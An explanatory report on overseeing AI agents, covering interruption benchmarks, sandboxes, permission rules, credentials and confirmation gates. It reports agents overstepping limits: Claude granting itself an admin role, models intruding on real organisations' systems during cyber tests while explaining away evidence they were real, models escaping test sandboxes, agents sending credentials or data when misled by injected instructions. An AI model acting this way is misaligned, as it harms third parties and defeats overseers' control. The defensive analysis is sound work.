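*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act on corrections they receive during a run. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, such as a shop, a forum and a map. Each task starts with a request that has been altered to omit a detail, contain a mistake or include an unnecessary condition. When the agent is about 60% of the way through, measured by the length of an earlier run, it receives a message that adds the detail, corrects the mistake or retracts the condition.

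The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed correctly, calculated from the paper's counts. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the message never came:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
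| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models used the message, and most successes came within ten actions of receiving it. Retractions helped least because an agent could sometimes reach the right answer even with the extra condition in place. In a separate test with up to three messages of mixed types, Opus reached 42% after the third, while DeepSeek did slightly worse after three messages than after two.

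Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still difficult, but the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the interruption, because the experiment has no comparison in which the agent gets the correct request from the start. If Opus would complete only 60% of the tasks that way, a late correction barely lowers its score. All six models also date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

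Zou and colleagues don't count errors by type, but they report that agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, and so report times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated both routes before answering.

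A harness can help prevent this. When a request changes, the harness can mark earlier results that depended on the old version and require the agent to reread the page before reporting anything.

The paper also suggests that stronger models handle late messages better, while weaker ones get confused by work they have already done, but the evidence that late messages are harder for weaker models is thin. Opus fits this pattern, as its success rate on one kind of interruption rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. But the rate for Sonnet, the second-best model, fell from 47% to 42%. Three of the four sets of results for Haiku are also identical to DeepSeek's on every website, which looks like a copying error.

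### How people interrupt agents in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study of deployed agents found that more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval more often but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

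The study also sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their apparent cause. The commonest were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people stopped it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
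| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure, though we can't tell from the study whether it stopped at the right moments.

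Anthropic concludes that users can supervise an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. Experienced users do seem to be paying attention, since they interrupt more often. But interruptions rise partly because users who have switched off approval can no longer correct the agent by rejecting an action, and have to interrupt it instead. The total number of corrections could therefore fall even as interruptions rise, and the study doesn't report how many harmful actions approvals or interruptions prevented.

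The change may have other causes, some of which Anthropic points out. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some beginners may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike working this way may quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Across the study's wider sample of agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures, like the overall 73%, are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also treats the 80% of calls with some safeguard as an upper limit on direct human oversight.

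Anthropic's conclusion is most convincing for programming, where people can test the code and undo a bad edit after noticing it. It is much weaker for the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a payment or deletion can take less than a second. Someone watching the agent is unlikely to interrupt in time, which is another reason for the harness to pause before an irreversible call.

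## Sandboxes and permission limits

An application can rule out some actions before an agent's run starts, which matters because a person watching the agent may be too slow to stop an action such as a payment. A sandbox limits what a running process can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces that limit regardless of what the agent tries to do. Permission rules limit what the agent may request, and the harness enforces them. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, limit what outside services will do for the agent.

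### What each limit stops

Suppose a user wants to keep Claude Code away from a file of passwords. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks the agent's built-in file tool and common shell commands that name the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule doesn't block a Python script that opens the file, because the harness checks only the command that starts the script. A sandbox that denies access to the file also blocks the script, because the operating system checks the process when it tries to open the file.

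Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's sandbox guide. The built-in file tools run outside it, so they can still read the password file if a user blocks it only in the sandbox settings. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

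| What the agent tries | Permission rule | Sandbox around shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Open the password file with the file tool | A deny rule for the file blocks it | Doesn't apply |
| Run a script that opens the file | A deny rule for the file doesn't match the command | Blocks it if the settings deny access to the file |
| Delete the project's notes with `rm` | A deny rule for `rm` blocks it | Allows it, because the project folder is writable |
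| Call `cancel_booking` on the airline's server | Can block it or require approval | Doesn't apply |

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so one rule can block both the file tool and a script from accessing a file. But the sandbox is off by default, and a user who writes a rule without turning on the sandbox may think the file is safer than it is.

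### File and network isolation

Claude Code and Codex isolate shell commands in much the same way. If the agent asks to run a project's tests in Claude Code's sandbox, this is what happens:

1. The harness starts the command through a sandboxing tool. On Linux, this is bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of the machine. On macOS, it is Seatbelt, a system framework that checks what a process does against a written profile.
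2. Any process that the command starts inherits the same limits.
3. If a process tries to write to a file, the operating system allows this in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and refuses it elsewhere.
4. If a process tries to connect to the internet, it finds no direct route. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to a proxy.
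5. The proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox, compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied hosts. It passes on requests to allowed hosts. If a host is on neither list, the command usually waits for a decision from the user or a reviewer model.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic provides no list of credential files to block, so the user has to specify them.

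Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to the project settings it loads at start-up and the scripts Git runs automatically, even if the user has made the rest of the working folder writable. A command that could edit these files could give itself wider permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex likewise keeps a project's `.git` folder and its own settings folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

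On Linux, Codex also uses seccomp, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks one of the ways programs on the same machine communicate.

Codex keeps network access off by default. A user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also enable a separate proxy feature, which limits access to listed hosts. If a host matches both an allow rule and a deny rule, the deny rule takes precedence. Users can easily misconfigure this because turning on network access and filtering it are separate settings.

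The file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a process can read a credential and send it anywhere. A process with no file limits can get unrestricted network access by changing a file that another program will run later.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test from February 2026 in which both kinds of limit would have helped. A company researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a task that included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's request had no mismatch to detect, because the request came from the user. A file limit would have stopped the theft if it covered the credential file, and a network limit would have stopped it if the server wasn't on the allowed list. With both in place, the credentials could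 still be protected if one list contained a mistake.

### Shells, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox around shell commands is the lightest kind of isolation. A container goes further by giving a program its own files and processes, though it shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel too, running on simulated hardware. They differ most in what they leave outside:

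| Type | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell | Shell commands and the processes they start | The agent program, its file tools and any connected MCP servers | Very low |
| Container | The whole agent program and its local tools | The host's other files and processes, and the kernel they share | Low |
| Virtual machine | Whatever the developer puts in it, with a separate kernel | The host's kernel, files and processes | High |

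In its comparison of these options, Anthropic advises against relying on the sandboxed shell alone for unsupervised agents, because much of the agent runs outside it. It also offers a sandbox runtime, still in preview, that applies the same bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits to the whole Claude Code program without a container.

A container or virtual machine protects only the parts of the host that the developer hasn't shared with it. If the agent can write to the project folder from inside, it can still ruin the project. The sandbox also doesn't protect remote services. The travel agent's `cancel_booking` tool changes a record on the airline's servers, so running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't protect the booking.

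A product that uses a virtual machine may run only part of its agent inside it. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that the agent could still respond to the user and help diagnose the fault. It also moved out locally installed MCP servers, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer. The company says that moving the loop had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that code the agent runs can reach. The MCP servers no longer have that boundary, so users or their administrators have to decide whether to trust each one.

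Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't detect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

The right choice depends partly on who uses the product. A programmer can often judge whether a shell command is safe to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic didn't expect the same of office workers, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't rely on the user to approve exceptions.

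### Sandbox modes and approval policies

Codex has one setting, the sandbox mode, for what the agent can do and another, the approval policy, for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common modes. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the project folder. In `danger-full-access`, it has no sandbox. Under the `untrusted` approval policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

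The two settings combine like this:

| Sandbox mode | With `on-request` | With `never` |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Reads files and can do nothing more |
| `workspace-write` | Works in the project folder, and asks before editing outside it or using the network | Works in the project folder and has to manage without anything outside it |

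With a sandbox, `never` is the stricter approval policy because nobody can approve an exception. It is dangerous with `danger-full-access`, where the agent has no sandbox boundary and cannot ask for approval. Users can also send approval requests to a reviewer model without changing the sandbox.

Claude Code separates the two in a similar way. In its auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

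That figure counts interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm. Switching off approval altogether would also eliminate the prompts. To show that sandboxing made the agent safer, Anthropic would have to compare harmful actions with and without it, which the post doesn't do. Anthropic calls the reduction safe because the sandbox contains the commands that no longer need approval, so the claim depends on how well the sandbox contains them. Developers outside Anthropic may see a different reduction, since the number of prompts depends on how often their work needs new hosts or folders.

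### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rules. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command that starts with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, Claude Code will block `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files, even if the user has a rule allowing it.

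Products check permission rules in different orders. Suppose a user allows all Git commands but wants to approve each push, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code asks before a push because it checks ask rules before allow rules. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for its agent software as deny, allow, ask, so an equivalent pair of rules would allow the push without asking. A team that copies its rules from one product to another should therefore test them again.

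Claude Code splits a chain of commands into parts, and each part must pass the permission rules for the chain to run without asking the user, so a rule that allows `npm test` doesn't let the agent append a deletion. But the rules match a command's text, not its effect. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` misses a push written in another form, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary.

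Allow rules can also cover much more than the user meant. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. That program can delete files, connect to the internet or start other programs that the rules would have blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules, which many users have, as essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. Allowing only one named script is no better if the agent can edit the script first. A sandbox reduces the danger by limiting the Python process itself, as long as the command stays inside the sandbox.

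OpenAI (2026) describes the narrower rules it uses for its own staff. Codex can run some read-only commands without approval, such as those that list or view proposed code changes on GitHub or inspect the state of a server cluster. Administrators also set requirements that staff cannot override, such as keeping the sandbox on.

A downloaded project can include its own settings file, and an attacker could put an allow rule in it. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's allow rules until the user has agreed to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules immediately because they only restrict the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which a project's contents took effect before the user had agreed to anything. The company fixed them by delaying the use of project settings until after the user agrees.

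### Rules about the order of calls

The rules so far apply to each call separately, but some calls are acceptable only after another has succeeded. For example, a shop's agent may look up an order only after confirming the customer's identity, because otherwise it could reveal private information to a stranger.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. A developer writes each rule in a small formal language. In simplified form, the rule for looking up an order is:

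```
before get_order_details(order):
    find_user_id_by_email(email) must have returned a user
    that user must own the order
    the order must exist
```

Agent-C records every tool call, its result and the relevant data, such as who owns an order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the record with the new call would still satisfy the rules. If it wouldn't, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. With open models, Agent-C can intervene during generation and regenerate a single argument, but with commercial models, which expose less of the generation process, it regenerates the whole call.

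Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card wanted the money sent to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do this even though its prompt stated the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline:

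| Model | Kept to the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Agent-C reaches 100% by design, since it blocks every call that breaks a rule. This shows that the enforcement works, but an agent can still do harm that no rule covers. A task counted as successful only if the agent also followed the rules. For Claude, rule-following rose by 22.6 percentage points and success by only 3.4, so most of the runs that Agent-C brought into compliance seem to have ended without completing the task. Still, blocking the forbidden calls didn't reduce the number of tasks that agents completed within the rules.

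Formal enforcement also did better than having another model judge the agent's behaviour. Open models followed the rules 38% of the time on average without safeguards and 74% with DynaGuard, a model that checks an agent's output against written policies. With AgentSpec, which checks actions against coded rules as the agent runs, the figure was 82%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably break stated rules less often, but a fixed rule holds however good the model is.

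A rule that requires a confirmed new booking before any call to `cancel_booking` would protect a customer who is rebooking but block one who only wants to cancel. The application therefore has to record which kind of request it is handling and apply the rule only to rebookings. Anyone who writes a rule about the order of calls needs to know exceptions like this one, or the rule will frustrate people with ordinary requests.

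### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that gave full administrative control over the account. A reviewer model detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

A sandbox or a simple permission rule might not have stopped this. The task required a connection to the cloud provider, so the sandbox had to permit it, and a rule that allowed the provider's command-line tool would have allowed this command too. A credential that could grant only the billing role would have stopped it, because the provider would have rejected a request for anything broader, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude overreaches like this, but a narrow credential is easy to set up if the developer knows in advance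 which roles the task needs.

A credential can limit which actions are permitted, what data they cover and how long access lasts. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for a single session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But an hour is long enough to delete a database, so the token's permissions still need to be limited.

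Applications can also keep real credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox contains only a special-purpose credential for Git. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the agent is pushing to the right branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts.

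Claude Code offers another method, called masking, for commands on the user's own machine. The command receives a placeholder instead of the real password or token, and the proxy swaps in the real value only on requests to hosts that the user has approved. The command can log in without ever holding the secret, so it can't leak it. But it can still do anything the token allows on those hosts, such as deleting a code repository, and only a token with narrower permissions prevents that.

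### Leaks through permitted connections

An agent that can read a file and contact an outside server may be able to send the file there, even if the user approved that server for another purpose. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let data out, and that some programs may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list.

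This happened with Cowork, whose virtual machine had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers because the agent's model runs there. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use the same connection to move a user's files into the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed, and every request had gone to an approved host. Anthropic now runs a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

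Anthropic concludes that allowing an agent to reach a host grants it every function available there. A developer who adds a host to the allowlist should therefore ask what the agent could do on that site with any account, including someone else's. Anthropic also notes that the established parts of its sandboxes, such as gVisor, which shields the host machine's kernel from containers, held up well, but a proxy the company had written itself failed.

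A sandbox also has no effect on what the application sends to the model. Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic or another chosen provider. A company that can't let a document leave its network has to keep the agent from reading it.

### When the boundary isn't there

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component such as bubblewrap is missing, but users can set it to exit instead. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so Claude may ask to run a failed command again outside it. A matching allow rule approves that second attempt automatically, so a user who has allowed every `curl` command, which transfers data over the internet, has also allowed those commands to run outside the sandbox.

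Much more serious failures came to light in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

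By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. Its assessment covers seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

In its July report, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In its September report, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by taking harmful actions to finish the task. It said this was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against misuse. A working boundary would have prevented the harm, but the tests had relied too heavily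 on that one layer of protection.

A sentence in a prompt cannot isolate a model, and here it gave the models false information about their environment. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet", which remains valid even if the configuration is wrong, instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment and monitor each run so that they can stop it.

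The check has to test the boundary itself rather than rely on the settings file or the agent's account of its surroundings. A tester can try to reach a server they control from inside the environment, then look at that server's log to see whether anything arrived. They should also try a connection that ought to work, because a network fault can look like good isolation. During the run, they can record traffic at a point the agent can't change. The agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for that record. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the most serious incident, the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated misled the monitor too.

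To find out whether Claude Code's sandbox is working, a user can ask Claude to create a harmless file in a folder that should be off limits. Typing a command to create the file at Claude Code's own prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because user-typed commands normally run outside it.

Checking the configuration won't find every weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic now recommends having a model look for such flaws under close supervision before testing begins, preferably inside a second sandbox.

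### What strict limits cost

Confining an agent this way also limits the useful work it can do. Besides Docker, most database tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox because they don't use its proxy, and some ways of signing in through a browser fail there on macOS. Anthropic's chat product runs code in temporary containers, which pose little danger to users' computers but can't work on the files stored there. Users are likely to turn off a sandbox that keeps breaking ordinary work.

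Widening the sandbox's boundary slightly is often enough. If a build tool needs to write to one more folder, the user can allow that folder and keep the rest of the sandbox in place. Exempting the tool would give it access to every file and host the user can reach. A developer can also give the agent a copy to work on and test its changes before they go live.

Limits can also make an agent more useful, because people will trust it with more. Anthropic publishes an example container with a restrictive firewall so that Claude Code can run unattended without asking for approval at each step. A company can give an agent to far more employees if the agent can only read a database than if it can change live records. In Agent-C's results, agents also completed slightly more tasks properly under strict rules.

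The objection is stronger when the agent's job requires the risky action. An agent that rebooks travel has to be able to cancel flights, and one that handles refunds has to be able to move money. A credential can cap the amount, and a sequence rule can require an identity check first. But neither shows whether a customer who has heard that only an aisle seat is left still wants to give up the old flight.

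## Asking a person to confirm an action

A confirmation gate is a point at which a specific action waits for a person's approval. The agent has already chosen the tool and filled in the arguments, but the harness holds the call until the person answers. For example, an application has to ask before it cancels a customer's old flight to get an aisle seat on a new one, because only the customer knows whether the seat is worth giving up the old flight.

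The gate has to be in the harness, because an agent can lose an instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's did.

### Questions, plans, gates and reviews

An application can involve a person at other points too:

| Form | When it happens | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Before the agent chooses an action | "Would an aisle seat do?" |
| Plan approval | Before the first step | "I'll find a seat, book it, then cancel your old flight." |
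| Confirmation gate | After the agent chooses an action, before it runs | "Book seat 14C and cancel booking TX4821?" |
| Review after the fact | Once the action has run | "You're now in seat 14C. Is that right?" |

Approving a plan doesn't replace a gate, because the details that matter may not exist yet. A customer who approves the plan in the table doesn't know that only an aisle seat is left or what it costs.

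Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is enough if the person notices any mistake and can still undo it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a hidden defect, they had not made the one check that would have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people missed errors when reading a list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

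Checking an agent's work partway through a task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, either only at the end or at intermediate points chosen to minimise the expected total time. Intermediate checks cut task time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The intermediate checks are meant to catch errors before the agent builds on them. An irreversible action still needs its own confirmation, whatever the schedule.

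### Which actions need a gate

An action may need confirmation if it is irreversible, costs a significant amount, reveals something to other people, or goes beyond what the user asked for. Confirmation may not be necessary if the user has already agreed to the consequence. A customer who writes "cancel TX4821, I know I'll lose the fare" has made the decision, and asking again only adds a click. If the customer writes just "cancel TX4821" and the agent then learns that the fare is non-refundable, the agent should ask, because the customer hasn't yet decided whether to lose the money.

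Practitioners make similar distinctions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 67% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Nearly all were more comfortable with read-only access, but 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which even a read-only call can reveal.

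Some cases are harder to sort.

Saving a draft email rarely needs confirmation, because the user can still read, change or delete it. Sending the email does, because the user can't take back what the recipient has read. This distinction depends on where the draft is saved. If colleagues share the mailbox, saving a draft about one of them may already reveal its contents.

LangChain's approval software lets a developer require approval based on a call's arguments, so a harness could ask for confirmation only when a call deletes more than, say, 20 files. An agent could get past that limit by deleting a thousand files one at a time, so the harness also needs to count deletions across the run. The count is only a rough guide to harm, because deleting the only copy of a contract may do more damage than deleting a thousand temporary files. A better rule would have the harness ask whenever it has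 no backup of the files, and use the count to catch mistakes about which files matter.

Steps that are harmless individually can do harm together. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

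To catch this, a harness has to track where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this conservatively. If an agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the monitor adds the histories of all those files to the new file's history. Before a consequential action, it compares that history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". On 120 test cases that broke a restriction, it identified 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% without the links between files.

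The monitor needs a complete record, which many real tools don't provide. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of those violations, and blocking every "unknown" case cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

### What the request should show

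Many approval prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example by naming a routine-looking script whose contents could do anything. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such prompts lead to harm.

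For the rebooking, a better request might look like this:

```
Replace your 09:40 flight with the 13:15?

You asked for:  A window seat on the next flight
Actions:        1. Book seat 14C (aisle), 13:15, for $310
                2. Cancel booking TX4821, 09:40, refund $250
Result:         You pay $60 more and get an aisle seat.
                No window seats are left.
Undo:           Not guaranteed. The airline may resell your old seat.
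Answer by:      10:20, when the hold on seat 14C ends

[Approve both]   [Change something]   [Reject and say why]
```

The harness should fill in the actions from the tool calls it is about to run and the prices from the airline's system. If the model writes this part, it can describe one action and request another, either by mistake or because it has been manipulated. The first line quotes the customer so they can compare the result with what they wanted without relying on memory. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether and how an action can be undone, since practitioners already consider this.

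Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each person to one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
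| The above, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to help further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The consequence statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. People may also trust a wrong statement without checking it. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, though they haven't tested whether reviewers would catch a false one.

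The choices a confirmation prompt offers matter as much as the information it shows. A customer who prefers a later flight can edit the request, and the harness should then show what the edited request would do before running it. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool more than once.

A rejection without a reason is ambiguous. The customer might object to the aisle seat, the $60 or changing flights at all. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. A request can let the user choose between "not this seat" and "don't change my flight", and the harness can enforce the second answer by blocking every cancellation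 for the rest of the run.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the fare rises from $310 to $390 while the customer is reading. If the harness treats the answer as permission to rebook in general, the customer pays $80 more than they agreed to. To prevent this, the harness can save the tool's name and arguments with the request and compare them with the call just before it runs. If anything has changed, it asks again. For a file, it needs to compare the contents too, since the agent could rewrite `report.csv` under the same name after the user approves sending it.

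Checking that a call matches its approval guarantees that the person approved that call, but not that its details were right. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that binds each approval to the proposal shown to the reviewer. In tests with loan requests, the system blocked every loan whose stated details exceeded the model's authority, but paid out several for which the model had understated the request.

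Approvals should also expire. The customer's answer is valid only while the airline is holding seat 14C. LangChain's software waits indefinitely for an answer, so the developer has to add the expiry. When the time runs out, the harness should leave the old booking unchanged and tell the customer.

Silence can't count as agreement, because the customer may not have seen the message. By default, the gate in Strands Agents, another agent library, accepts only "yes", "y" or the value `true` and cancels the call otherwise, according to its documentation, *Human in the Loop*. A developer can require the user to type "confirm" instead. This makes accidental approval less likely, but the user can still type the word without reading what they are approving.

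Some products infer approval from something the user said earlier. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their prompt. This did little harm because a draft is easy to delete, and a user who asks for one would probably find it irritating to be asked to confirm. But the setting's label implied that the chatbot would ask, and the user could only stop it from inferring permission by blocking the tool.

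One approval can also cover more than the user realises. If a developer turns on the "trust" option in Strands Agents, a user who answers "trust" when the agent asks to delete log files also approves every later call to the same deletion tool in that session, whatever it deletes. The developer can exempt particular tools so that every call to them needs approval. Michael and Roesner found that folder permissions in Claude Cowork remained active in old sessions, and that users couldn't revoke them within the app. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date, but any "always allow" button raises the same questions about which calls it covers, how long it lasts and how the user can revoke it.

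### How users respond to permission prompts

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests unread after many of them. Anthropic published figures on this in August 2026, when it announced that a reviewer model would check actions by default on most Claude Code plans, in place of the user:

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
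| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Rules that allow any shell command | 5% |
| Rules that allow any program in a language such as Python | a further 43% |
| Users who had turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had one that lets the agent run more or less anything.

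People could approve 97% of requests even if they read every one carefully. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 99%. The same users evidently push back more on plans, which may mean they read individual requests less carefully. But people reject plans for many ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different design, while a command to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. Testing whether people notice harmful requests requires an experiment in which the researchers know which requests are harmful.

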